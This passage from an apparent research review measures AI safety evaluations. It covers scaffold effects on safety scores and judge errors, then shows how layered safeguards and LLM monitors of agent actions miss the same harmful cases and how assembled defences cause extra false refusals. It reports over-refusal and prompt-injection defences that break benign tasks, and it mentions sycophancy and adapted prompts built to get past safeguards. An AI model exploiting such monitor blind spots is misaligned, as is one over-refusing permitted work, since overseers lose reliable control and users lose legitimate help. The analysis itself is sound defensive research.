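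The results for Opus and Llama 4 resemble the invented two-by-two table. Together the two models average 30.0% with direct calls and 31.0% with map-reduce, but the interaction between model and scaffold is 35.6 points. Each model answered about 500 questions per scaffold, so chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. A company that chose Opus because it scored best of the five models with direct calls would have had only the third best with map-reduce.

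Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for their workers. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 26%. Opus resisted agreement 18.7% of the time when it had mentioned these views and 46.0% of the time when it had not. Passing on the user's views may therefore put the workers under the same pressure to agree, but this comparison cannot establish the cause because the questions in the two groups differ. DeepSeek mentioned the user's views most often of all the models, yet it lost only 4.2 points.

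Averages therefore predict reasonably well how a scaffold like ReAct will affect a typical model's safety scores across a mix of benchmarks, but they are a poor guide for a company that has one model and cares about one kind of harm.

### A reliability of 0.251

Many comparisons of models reduce safety to one composite score. Gringras tested whether such a score would rank models the same way with other benchmarks and scaffolds, using a reliability measure called the generalizability coefficient:

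G = (variance from lasting differences between models) / (that variance + error variance)

The error variance arises because particular benchmarks and scaffolds affect models differently. G ranges from 0, when the composite score reflects no lasting differences between models, to 1, when it reflects only those differences.

For the five models with complete data, G was 0.251. Gringras estimates the variance from lasting differences between models at 0.00069, which implies an error variance of about 0.0021. Lasting differences typically move a model's score 2.6 points from the models' average, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds moves it 4.5 points.

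However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, mainly because there are only five models, so the composite score could be worthless or quite good. The data give a company no basis for approving a model on such a score, though they do not prove that composite scores are unreliable. Small changes to the analysis also change the estimate of G a lot. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0.37 when Gemini is included using a method that allows for missing data.

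The low estimate is mainly a result of models ranking differently on different benchmarks, not of scaffolds. These ranking differences account for 59% of the total variance in this analysis. A company that knows which harm it cares about can avoid much of this problem by using the score for that harm.

### Other comparisons of scaffolds

Gringras built simple scaffolds for the study, without retrieval. Some researchers who compared scaffolds that developers use for agents have found the same pattern. In *AgentCanary* (2026), eight open models did the same security tasks in three agent frameworks. The frameworks' average scores were almost equal, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3, but individual models' scores changed by up to 15 points between frameworks, and no framework was best for every model.

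*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) gives weaker evidence on a question closer to the help desk's, whether an assistant follows a company's rules. Four models each handled 156 banking cases in five scaffolds. Qwen3.8-flash-next followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. It ranked first of the four models in one of these scaffolds and last in the other. The scaffold clearly mattered for two models and had no visible effect on another, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. The evidence that the effect depends on the model is inconclusive, because a direct test of that interaction gave a p-value of 0.07. This means that if the scaffolds affected all four models alike, differences this large would still appear about 7% of the time.

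Naik and colleagues found much less variation. When they gave each model the same system prompt and tools in three commercial frameworks, its average score varied by only 1.1 to 3.7 points. This may be partly because most of their tasks were ordinary office work with no hazard. The gaps were larger on some kinds of task. On email tasks, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 69.0 in one framework and 86.0 in another, although this was the most extreme of many comparisons and may be partly due to chance.

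*V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that, on tasks for coding agents, the choice of scaffold affected safety more for stronger models than for weaker ones. Safety may therefore still depend on the scaffold as models improve.

### Changes in behaviour and changes in measurement

A new template or scaffold can change both what a model does and how the test scores its answers. Gringras examined this by asking 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Across five models, the safe rate in open-ended form was 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

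These gaps reflect differences in scoring as well as behaviour, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was equally lenient to every model could not explain all of the gaps. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points in open-ended form and Opus gained 32.9, so GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice format and Opus in the open-ended one. We can't tell from the study how much of this comes from the models and how much from the scoring. In either case, a help desk should prefer scores from open-ended tests, because its users ask open-ended questions.

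Scoring also accounted for part of Opus's loss with map-reduce. The scoring program could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers in that scaffold and counted them as unsafe. Excluding unreadable answers reduces the loss on multiple-choice questions from 14.7 points to 10.7.

When a language model judges the responses, the judge's prompt can also affect measured safety. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 prompts for one judge, and DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. This 24.2-point range is larger than nearly all the scaffold effects in Gringras's study. Most of the variation came from rewording the prompt without changing its structure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that changing the scoring method moved the unsafe response rate more than changing the set of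 test prompts.

A judge's errors can reverse a result. In Weidener and colleagues' first analysis, telling DeepSeek R1 to refuse when in doubt appeared to lower its refusal rate from 93.3% with no system prompt to 77.2%, because one of the three judges had often failed to classify R1's long answers and had marked them as non-responses. Without those labels, the rate rose from 15.0% to 31.1%.

Random variation between runs can also look like a template effect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, now an old model, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. For 32% of the prompts, the model refused in some runs and complied in others. Many of these differences cancel out in an overall refusal rate, but a company that compares two templates by running a few dozen queries once with each could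 easily mistake random differences for an effect of the template.

To find out what a new template does, the company can run the old and new versions several times on the same queries and score all the responses with the same judge and judge prompt. Someone should also read a sample of the responses to catch scoring errors. In a side test of commercial frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The scoring program had mistaken the word "I" in phrases like "I can determine that" for an answer letter. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points.

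## Whether layered safeguards fail on the same inputs

Companies often put several safeguards around one model so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. A harmful case gets through only if every safeguard misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that get through.

If safeguards miss inputs independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates, so it falls quickly with each added layer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail together, the chance stays at 10% because nine of them add no protection.

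### The joint miss rate of two layers

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Phi (φ) is the correlation between the two layers' records over the same harmful cases, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The equation is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the rate at which both layers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second corrects for any correlation. Component scores provide p₁ and p₂, but they are not enough to calculate phi.

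Without phi, the separate scores give only limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

The joint rate reaches the upper limit when the better layer misses only cases that the other layer misses too.

A small phi isn't always good news. When p₁ is the smaller rate, the largest possible phi is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

The phi correlation between two layers' misses can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. For miss rates of 10.5% and 85.7%, the maximum is 0.14, so a phi of 0.14 would mean that the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

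Both layers also have to judge the same text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which measures a stack of seven safeguards, distinguishes layers that are weak on the same kinds of behaviour from layers that fail on the same prompt. A prompt gets through the whole stack only if every layer fails on it.

### Rules and language models on the same 560 actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safeguards miss the same action. The safeguards check an AI agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, before they run. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for fixed patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Nobody adapted the actions to get past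 the safeguards, so the results describe ordinary errors, not resistance to attack.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. Independence predicts that both would miss about 6 of them (1.1%), but both missed 29 (5.2%). Phi is therefore

φ = (0.0518 − 0.1054²) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) = 0.43

The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions. Together with Opus they should have missed 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%.

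To compare such results, Yang defines the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate if each of them missed at the stack's geometric mean rate, g:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.3, so the second judge adds about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and n = 2.1, so together they protect about as well as two independent layers.

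The table covers all ten pairs. The predicted numbers come from multiplying the miss rates, and the others are Yang's.

| Pair | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 |
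| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.4 | 5 | 1.57 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 |

Every pair of judges missed far more actions together than multiplying their individual miss rates predicts, while pairs of a judge and the rules came close to the prediction. Yang collected the Claude judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, largely because the new run used an older version of Sonnet, but the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. Which safeguards fail together may therefore be more stable than how often each one fails.

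Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, formed between 1.31 and 1.43 equivalent layers with each of the other four on two of the three sets of actions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes similar overlap in a labelling task with a panel of nine language models. The average phi between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent voters:

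9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This figure measures how reliable the panel's average vote is, so it is not comparable with Yang's. The joint errors are more relevant to a stack of guards. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Better judges may not stop layered safeguards from failing on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models' answers and finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure how often two guards miss the same harmful case, since guards that both miss it always give the same wrong label. But the results suggest that models from different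 developers make similar mistakes for similar reasons.

### How far the result for rules can be trusted

The rules and Opus had only seven joint misses. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the predicted 1.4%. Yang also ran tests to confirm independence, setting their limits before collecting the final verdicts. No pair passed the main test. All four pairs that included the rules passed a weaker test, but Yang discarded it because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose errors are clearly correlated, passed it too. The data show no correlation between the rules and the judges, but they do not establish independence.

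The actions also favoured the rules. All three sets of actions came from the project that developed the rules. The developers had tuned the rules on one set and added more rules after some of the failures on another. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions on these two sets, but 52.9% on the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems that the rules did not target.

Yang then tried a set of risky commands from another research team. Every safeguard missed most of the 558 cases that all of them judged, with the rules missing 431. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap in misses and 1 means independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Pairs of judges overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19. Even for the rules and a judge, multiplying their miss rates would have clearly underestimated how often both missed the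 same case.

A second layer that fails independently of the first is not much use if it misses most cases. Opus and Haiku together missed 5.2% of harmful actions, which is 49% of what Opus missed alone. An independent second layer would therefore beat Haiku only if it missed fewer than 49% of harmful actions. The rules missed 52.9%, so they would do slightly worse than Haiku even if they were independent of Opus. In Yang's comparisons on the cloud actions, stacks of rules and a judge were significantly better than stacks of two judges in at most one of twelve cases.

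The number of equivalent layers can be high despite this weakness. A second, much smaller set of 50 rules missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. If these rules were paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, the pair would have 1.87 equivalent layers even if the rules caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the corresponding minimum next to each result.

### A better score that added nothing

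An extra layer is useful to the extent that it catches what the other layers miss. Twenty-nine harmful actions got past both Haiku and Opus. Sonnet caught 83% of all harmful actions but only three of those 29, so adding it to the other two barely helped.

Improving an existing layer can be just as ineffective. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which reduced the rules' own miss rate by about a quarter, from 13.4% to 10.0%. But in stacks with any three of the four judges, the extended rules caught exactly the same leaks as before. The pack newly caught 17 harmful actions in the cloud set, but all four judges had already caught all of them.

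The pack made the rules look less independent of Haiku. On the cloud actions, the two layers went from 2.03 equivalent layers to 1.81, although they still jointly missed two actions. The rules had improved only on actions that Haiku already caught, so Haiku also missed a larger share of the actions the rules still missed. A company should therefore use phi and equivalent layers to choose which layers to try together, and judge the finished stack by its joint misses.

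This was one pack, and nearly all the actions it newly caught came from one set. Other improvements may well add coverage, but a better solo score isn't enough to show that they do.

### When a person has to decide

The safeguards could also return "review", which refers the action to a person and counts as a catch in the figures so far. That is reasonable if someone is available to decide before the action runs. But if a help desk's guard refers a doubtful response to a colleague and sends it to the employee anyway, the referral should count as a miss.

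GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other four safeguards each did so for between 2 and 17. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, about the same as the others. When added to the three Claude judges, GPT-5.5 caught 21 of the 26 actions that all three had missed under the first count, but only 13 of 32 under the second.

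Yang lists five conclusions as reversing depending on whether referrals counted as catches, although some only became weaker or stronger. For instance, GPT-5.5's errors seemed less correlated with the other judges' errors when referrals counted, and about half of its apparent advantage as a judge from another company disappeared when they did not. In all five cases, GPT-5.5 looked better when referrals counted as catches.

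How referrals are counted also affects how much the rules add. When referrals count as misses, all four judges missed 19 harmful actions, and the rules caught 17 of them. When referrals count as catches, all four judges missed five, and the rules caught three. A company should therefore decide what happens to a referral before it compares stacks.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Decades before language models, software engineers working on critical systems sometimes had several teams write the same program independently, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

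Each program was very reliable on its own. Across a million test cases, six never failed and the worst failed in just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which more than one failed. There were 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had not copied from one another, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Several programmers used the angle between three points to check whether the points lie on a straight line, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed every time the second did. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave similar answers.

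Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how this can happen. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Suppose that two programs fail independently on any given input. Then

chance that both fail = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term is the usual product. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even two programs written in complete isolation will then fail together more often than the product predicts.

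When some inputs are harder than others, programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the rest has between a 10% and a 70% chance of making a randomly chosen program fail. Such a program fails 0.58% of the time. If two of them failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

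The same model could explain how often Yang's two judges, Haiku and Opus, miss the same harmful actions, without any further connection between them. Suppose that 21.4% of the harmful actions are hard, and that each judge independently misses 49.2% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all harmful actions, and both miss the same 5.2%, as Yang observed.

It is harder to establish whether difficulty explains the overlap. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other safeguards missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which safeguards were included and how referrals were counted. The rest could come from something else the judges share, or from difficulty this measure did not detect. Yang also checked whether disguised commands were a shared weakness and found the opposite tendency, though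 very few joint misses involved such commands.

Layers can also fail together because one event disables them all, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration damaged all three copies of a part. In a language-model pipeline, retrieved documents could be a common cause. If two guards both read the documents, harmless text in them may cause both guards to miss a harmful query. Making one guard read only the query would remove that cause, even if some queries remained hard for both guards.

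### Choosing layers that find different things hard

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs written with deliberately different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, as with the help desk's model and guard. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

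Yang's results with the rules may be explained by the rules and the language model missing different commands. A pattern search is likely to miss a dangerous command if nobody wrote a pattern for it, however obvious the danger is. A language model may catch that command but miss one that matches a pattern exactly. Two language models are more likely to miss the same commands.

Littlewood and colleagues warn that a company can sacrifice too much reliability for diversity. If method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs written with A may fail together less often than one written with each method. They also caution against assuming a negative covariance, an assumption they think nobody could currently justify for a real system.

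Correlated layers can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues point out that Knight and Leveson also formed groups of three programs that decided by majority vote. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. A stack of guards differs in that it needs only one guard to catch the problem. But it is a mistake to claim the reliability that independent layers would have. In Yang's data, adding Haiku to Opus roughly halved the misses, whereas independence would have divided them by almost ten.

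Dung and Mai applied the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave safely through its training or design. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or models that only pretend to be aligned. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one shared almost all of their weaknesses. There was much less overlap between two less similar techniques, having AI systems debate in front of a human judge and changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These two clearly shared only one weakness, which is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways.

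Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as existing techniques. Yang's rules, for example, caught leaks that a fourth judge missed. But Dung and Mai's comparison consists of their own judgements, which they call exploratory. Nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it, because it contains no failure rates and two techniques with the same weakness don't necessarily fail on the same occasion.

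### When multiplying is a fair approximation

Two layers fail independently overall if one has the same miss rate on every case and the layers fail independently on each individual case, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) explain in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*. The other layer's miss rate can vary from case to case. For example, suppose a help desk employee checks a random fifth of all responses before they go out and recognises every unsafe one among them. This check misses 80% of unsafe responses of every kind. If an output guard misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 8%, whichever kinds the guard misses most often. If the employee also overlooks subtle cases, the calculation no longer holds.

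Few guards miss every kind of harmful case at the same rate, so the company usually has to run both layers on the same harmful cases. It can then compare the second layer's overall miss rate with its miss rate on the cases that the first layer missed. If the two are about equal, multiplying the layers' overall miss rates is a reasonable way to estimate how often both will miss. In Yang's data, the rules missed 13.4% of all harmful actions and 12% of those that Opus missed, while Haiku missed 10.5% of all harmful actions but 49% of those that Opus missed. The test cases should resemble the company's own, because the rules looked much less independent on another team's commands.

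Checking that each pair of layers fails independently does not show that three or more layers do. Suppose harmful cases fall into four equal groups. The first layer misses groups 1 and 4, the second misses 2 and 4, and the third misses 3 and 4. Each layer misses half of the cases and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as expected if the two layers fail independently. But all three miss group 4, so their joint miss rate is 25% rather than the 12.5% expected under independence.

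If the company can't run both layers on the same cases, Bishop and colleagues offer an upper limit on how often both miss the same case that is tighter than the smaller miss rate. They developed it for a nuclear reactor's protection system, where engineers knew how often the hardware in one channel failed for each type of emergency but had only an overall failure rate for the software in the other channel.

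The same method works for guards. Suppose a help desk sorts harmful queries into three types and knows how often its rule-based guard misses each one:

| Type of harmful query | Share of harmful queries | Rule-based guard's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for passwords | 50% | 2% |
| Attempts to read colleagues' files | 40% | 10% |
| Everything else | 10% | 60% |

The rule-based guard misses 11% overall. A second guard, based on a language model, misses 5% overall, but the company doesn't know which types it misses. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.55%. In the worst case, all of the second guard's misses are in the last row, where the first guard is weakest. It would then miss half of those queries, and the joint miss rate would be

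10% × 50% × 60% = 3%

This 3% is over five times the product but below the 5% limit that the overall scores give. The calculation assumes the two guards miss independently within each type. That was plausible for the reactor, where every emergency of one type needed the same equipment. It is less plausible for "everything else" at a help desk, which could include blunt requests that both guards catch and subtle ones that both miss. Then even 3% would be too low, and the company would need the two guards' verdicts on the same queries.

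## What changes when safeguards are assembled

The formula for the joint miss rate holds only if every layer checks the same text, but one part of a pipeline can rewrite, shorten or block what the next part reads. Even a complete record of which cases each safeguard misses on its own may therefore not predict which cases the safeguards miss together.

Suppose the help desk adds a component that shortens each query to its keywords, which improves the search. The input guard flags the full question "How can I read my manager's email without her noticing?", but if the shortening comes first, the guard receives "read manager email" and passes it. The tester recorded g_in(q), but this pipeline computes g_in(s(q)), where s is the shortening, and that result is not in the records. If the guard runs first, it flags the question as it did in the test. The two pipelines have the same parts with the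 same scores, so a configuration has to specify the order of the parts as well as which parts it includes.

Guards that can only pass or block a single query don't cause this problem. Whatever their order, the queries that get through are those that every guard passes. But the order still affects what a tester can learn about each part, because a later part never receives what an earlier one blocked. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with Anthropic's Opus 5, which runs behind an input classifier. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused a further 6.2%. The model's own false refusal rate could be anywhere between 6.2% and 23.6%, depending on how it would have answered the blocked prompts. Removing the classifier might therefore lower F by anywhere from 0 to 17.4 percentage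 points.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed compare how a stack of safeguards performs with what separate tests of each safeguard predict. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Two filters look for unusual wording, two probes read the model's internal activations, and a guard model classifies prompts and responses. The other two safeguards change how the model generates its response. One is a system prompt that encourages refusals. The other is an aggregator that has the model respond to four slightly garbled copies of the prompt, then refuses or answers as the majority of those responses did.

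The test covered 100 harmful behaviours, with prompts adapted to get past the safeguards. Its failure rates are therefore much higher than a company would find with ordinary queries. The unprotected model failed on 7% of behaviours with plain prompts and on 74% with adapted ones.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

- Whether the same behaviours are vulnerable. Each safeguard faces prompts adapted to it, and the tester compares which behaviours get past each one.
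- Whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. Both receive identical text.
- How often the assembled stack fails when the tester runs all of it.

A tester can't derive one of these from another. Two safeguards may both be vulnerable on the same behaviour but to different prompts, in which case each would catch the prompt that gets past the other. Comparing safeguards by behaviour or by prompt also doesn't account for any interference between them in the assembled stack.

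On the first measure, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had a phi between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same test on the unprotected model agreed just as closely, with an average phi of 0.62, so the pairs gave no evidence of a shared weakness specific to their mechanisms. The difficulty of the behaviours accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

The second measure can mislead in a different way. On 800 shared prompts, one filter and one probe had a phi of 1 because neither blocked anything and both passed on the unprotected model's responses. Four of the seven safeguards passed on those responses for at least 770 of the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts. This also helps identify safeguards whose blocking achieves little. When one probe was used with a second model, Llama-2-7B, it blocked 514 of the 800 prompts,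 but the failures hardly changed because most of the blocked prompts would not have worked anyway.

### The stack with and without its guard

For the third measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that the stack would fail on the behaviours that had got past every part separately. They then tested the assembled stack three times on all 100 behaviours. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed.

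| Model and stack | Predicted from the parts | Measured | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six parts without the guard | 47.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| Vicuna, all seven parts | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2, six parts without the guard | 1.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2, all seven parts | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Without the guard, the Vicuna stack failed on 57% of behaviours instead of the predicted 47%, so it improved on its best part by 7 points rather than 17. With the guard, it failed in 7 of 300 attempts when 5 failures were predicted, which is too few to tell whether the prediction was wrong. Nearly all of this stack's protection came from the guard, whose own score depended heavily on the test. The guard let through 3% of attempts with one kind of adapted prompt and 19% with another.

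Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the parts. But their figures suggest that random variation between runs could explain much of it. Suppose two safeguards do nothing at all. In separate tests, each will fail on about 74% of behaviours, but not on exactly the same ones, because the adapted prompts differ from run to run. With a phi of 0.62, both will fail on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

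The tester would predict that the pair fails on 67% of behaviours, but the assembled pair still does nothing and fails on 74%. This 7-point gap arises without any interference and is about as large as the 7-to-9-point gaps that the study measured for four real pairs. Combining six noisy records instead of two makes the error larger. The results are good evidence that such predictions are too optimistic, but weak evidence that the safeguards interfered with one another.

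### Refusals that no part makes alone

The evidence of interference is much stronger for false refusals, because the prompts were fixed and the results were identical in all three rounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of them. With one safeguard at a time, the number of refusals ranged from 8 for each filter to 39 for the system prompt.

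When tested separately, the parts together refused 60 of the 100 prompts. If the parts could only block, the stack would refuse exactly those 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no part had refused alone. Without the guard, the gap was slightly larger, with the stack refusing 82 prompts and the separate parts 56.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two parts that alter generation, the cautious system prompt and the aggregator. Suppose the model answers a harmless question when only the system prompt is added. With only the aggregator, the model refuses one of the four garbled copies, so the aggregator returns an answer. With both, the model refuses three of the copies, and the aggregator returns a refusal. The probes may add refusals because they read activations that the other parts have altered. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test just the system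 prompt and the aggregator together on harmless prompts, so it doesn't isolate their effect.

The 83% is close to the 81% that the separate rates would give if the parts refused independently, but only because two errors in that estimate nearly cancelled out. The parts tended to refuse the same prompts, which reduced the share refused by at least one part to 60%, and assembling them then added 23 points. A company that had assumed independence might therefore wrongly conclude that its method worked. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, 90% were refused by at least one part on its own, and the stack refused all but two.

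Developers estimate a pipeline's false-refusal rate from the separate rates of its components. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots with seven layers of defence, uses published figures for each kind of layer to estimate that the system would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries. It then models design changes intended to bring the rate below 3%. Such estimates leave out any refusals that occur only when the layers run together.

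The 83% may not be typical of current products, because Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are small, old models and the test used only one order of the safeguards. The Llama-2 test could not confirm the result, because the model refused half of the harmless prompts without any safeguards and all of them with the stack. The harmful-prompt results also depend on noisy graders. When the main grader received the same input twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases, and two different graders agreed on only 78% to 87% of responses. Errors of this size cannot explain why the guard lowered failures from 74% to 3%, but they make differences of a few percentage points between the other safeguards uncertain.

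### How one safeguard breaks another's work

In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined logs to find where assembled safeguards go wrong. They combined 13 defences for AI agents in 66 configurations and gave each configuration 40 harmless tasks, such as editing a file or sending a message. The agent ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and completed 32 of the 40 tasks without any defences. They counted a task as failed if the agent refused it or carried it out wrongly, so their failure rate includes more than false refusals.

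One of the defences marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognise it. Another removes text that looks like a command. The agent completed 27 of 40 tasks with only the first defence and 29 with only the second. These two runs failed on at most 13 + 11 = 24 different tasks, so an agent with both defences that failed only on those tasks would complete at least 16. With both defences, the agent completed 8. Repeated runs can differ by a few tasks, but probably not by enough to explain this.

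In one task, for example, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The cleaner skips text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally have left the title alone. But the marker ran first and made the text longer, so the cleaner treated "Help" as a command and deleted it. When Chen, Li and colleagues put the cleaner first, the agent copied the title correctly in all four runs. In another task, the marker changed a file's identifier, and the agent could no longer find the file. Changing the order isn't always enough. Two cleaners each deleted information the agent needed, whichever ran first.

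Results for pairs of defences don't necessarily predict results for larger stacks. When a second cleaner ran between the marker and the first cleaner, the agent completed 21 tasks instead of 8. Adding a fourth defence, which checks the agent's actions against the user's request, reduced the number to 2, or 5%. Each of the four defences allowed at least 23 when run alone.

Three of the researchers compared the logs of the 38 failures with runs of the separate defences and smaller stacks. They classified 18 as compounded blocks, meaning failures that occurred only when the defences' restrictions combined. In another 12, one defence had changed or removed information that a later one used. Only 6 matched a failure of a single defence, and 2 were unclear. Some of the 18 may be chance failures, but the 30 failures in the first two groups would have been hard to predict from tests of the separate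 defences.

Chen, Li and colleagues then repaired one handoff by keeping a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from. They left the defences and their order unchanged, and task success rose from 5% to 35%. This shows that lost information caused many of the failures, although the repaired stack still did worse than any of its four defences alone.

The damage also depended on the base model. With the original stack, task completion fell from 77.5% to 47.5% for Qwen-Max and from 82.5% to 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while for Gemini it fell by 75 points. The most common visible problem with Gemini was tool calls in the wrong format. A company that replaces its base model should therefore repeat its tests of the stack on harmless requests, even if the safeguards stay the same.

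Repairs to a stack need the same check. When a coding agent tried to improve a different stack using only the defences' source code, the stack's success rate on a few harmless tasks fell from 100% to 71%.

### A reranker without its memory store

Some ordinary software errors also appear only after the components are assembled. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences for an agent that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them later. Three screen each message before the agent stores anything from it. The fourth, a reranker, checks the retrieved memories and drops any that seem untrustworthy. Bhowmik used only harmless conversations, to find out how much the defences impair the agent when nobody is attacking it.

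In the combined version, each defence was a layer of code around the next one. The reranker was written to access the memory store directly, but it reached another defence instead and failed on every question. The problem was easy to notice because the program crashed, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the reranker had returned an empty list, the agent would have answered without its memories, and the results might have looked like a real loss of performance caused by the defences.

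Once the stack worked, Bhowmik found no sign that combining its components compounded their drawbacks. The stack was as accurate as the message-screening model alone in all five conversations, and its extra use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) was the sum of the separate amounts, 1.5% and 3.0%. This is evidence that the components of a stack don't always interfere with each other, but the test was mild because the screening defences blocked only 9 of 2,250 messages and so had little opportunity to affect the reranker.

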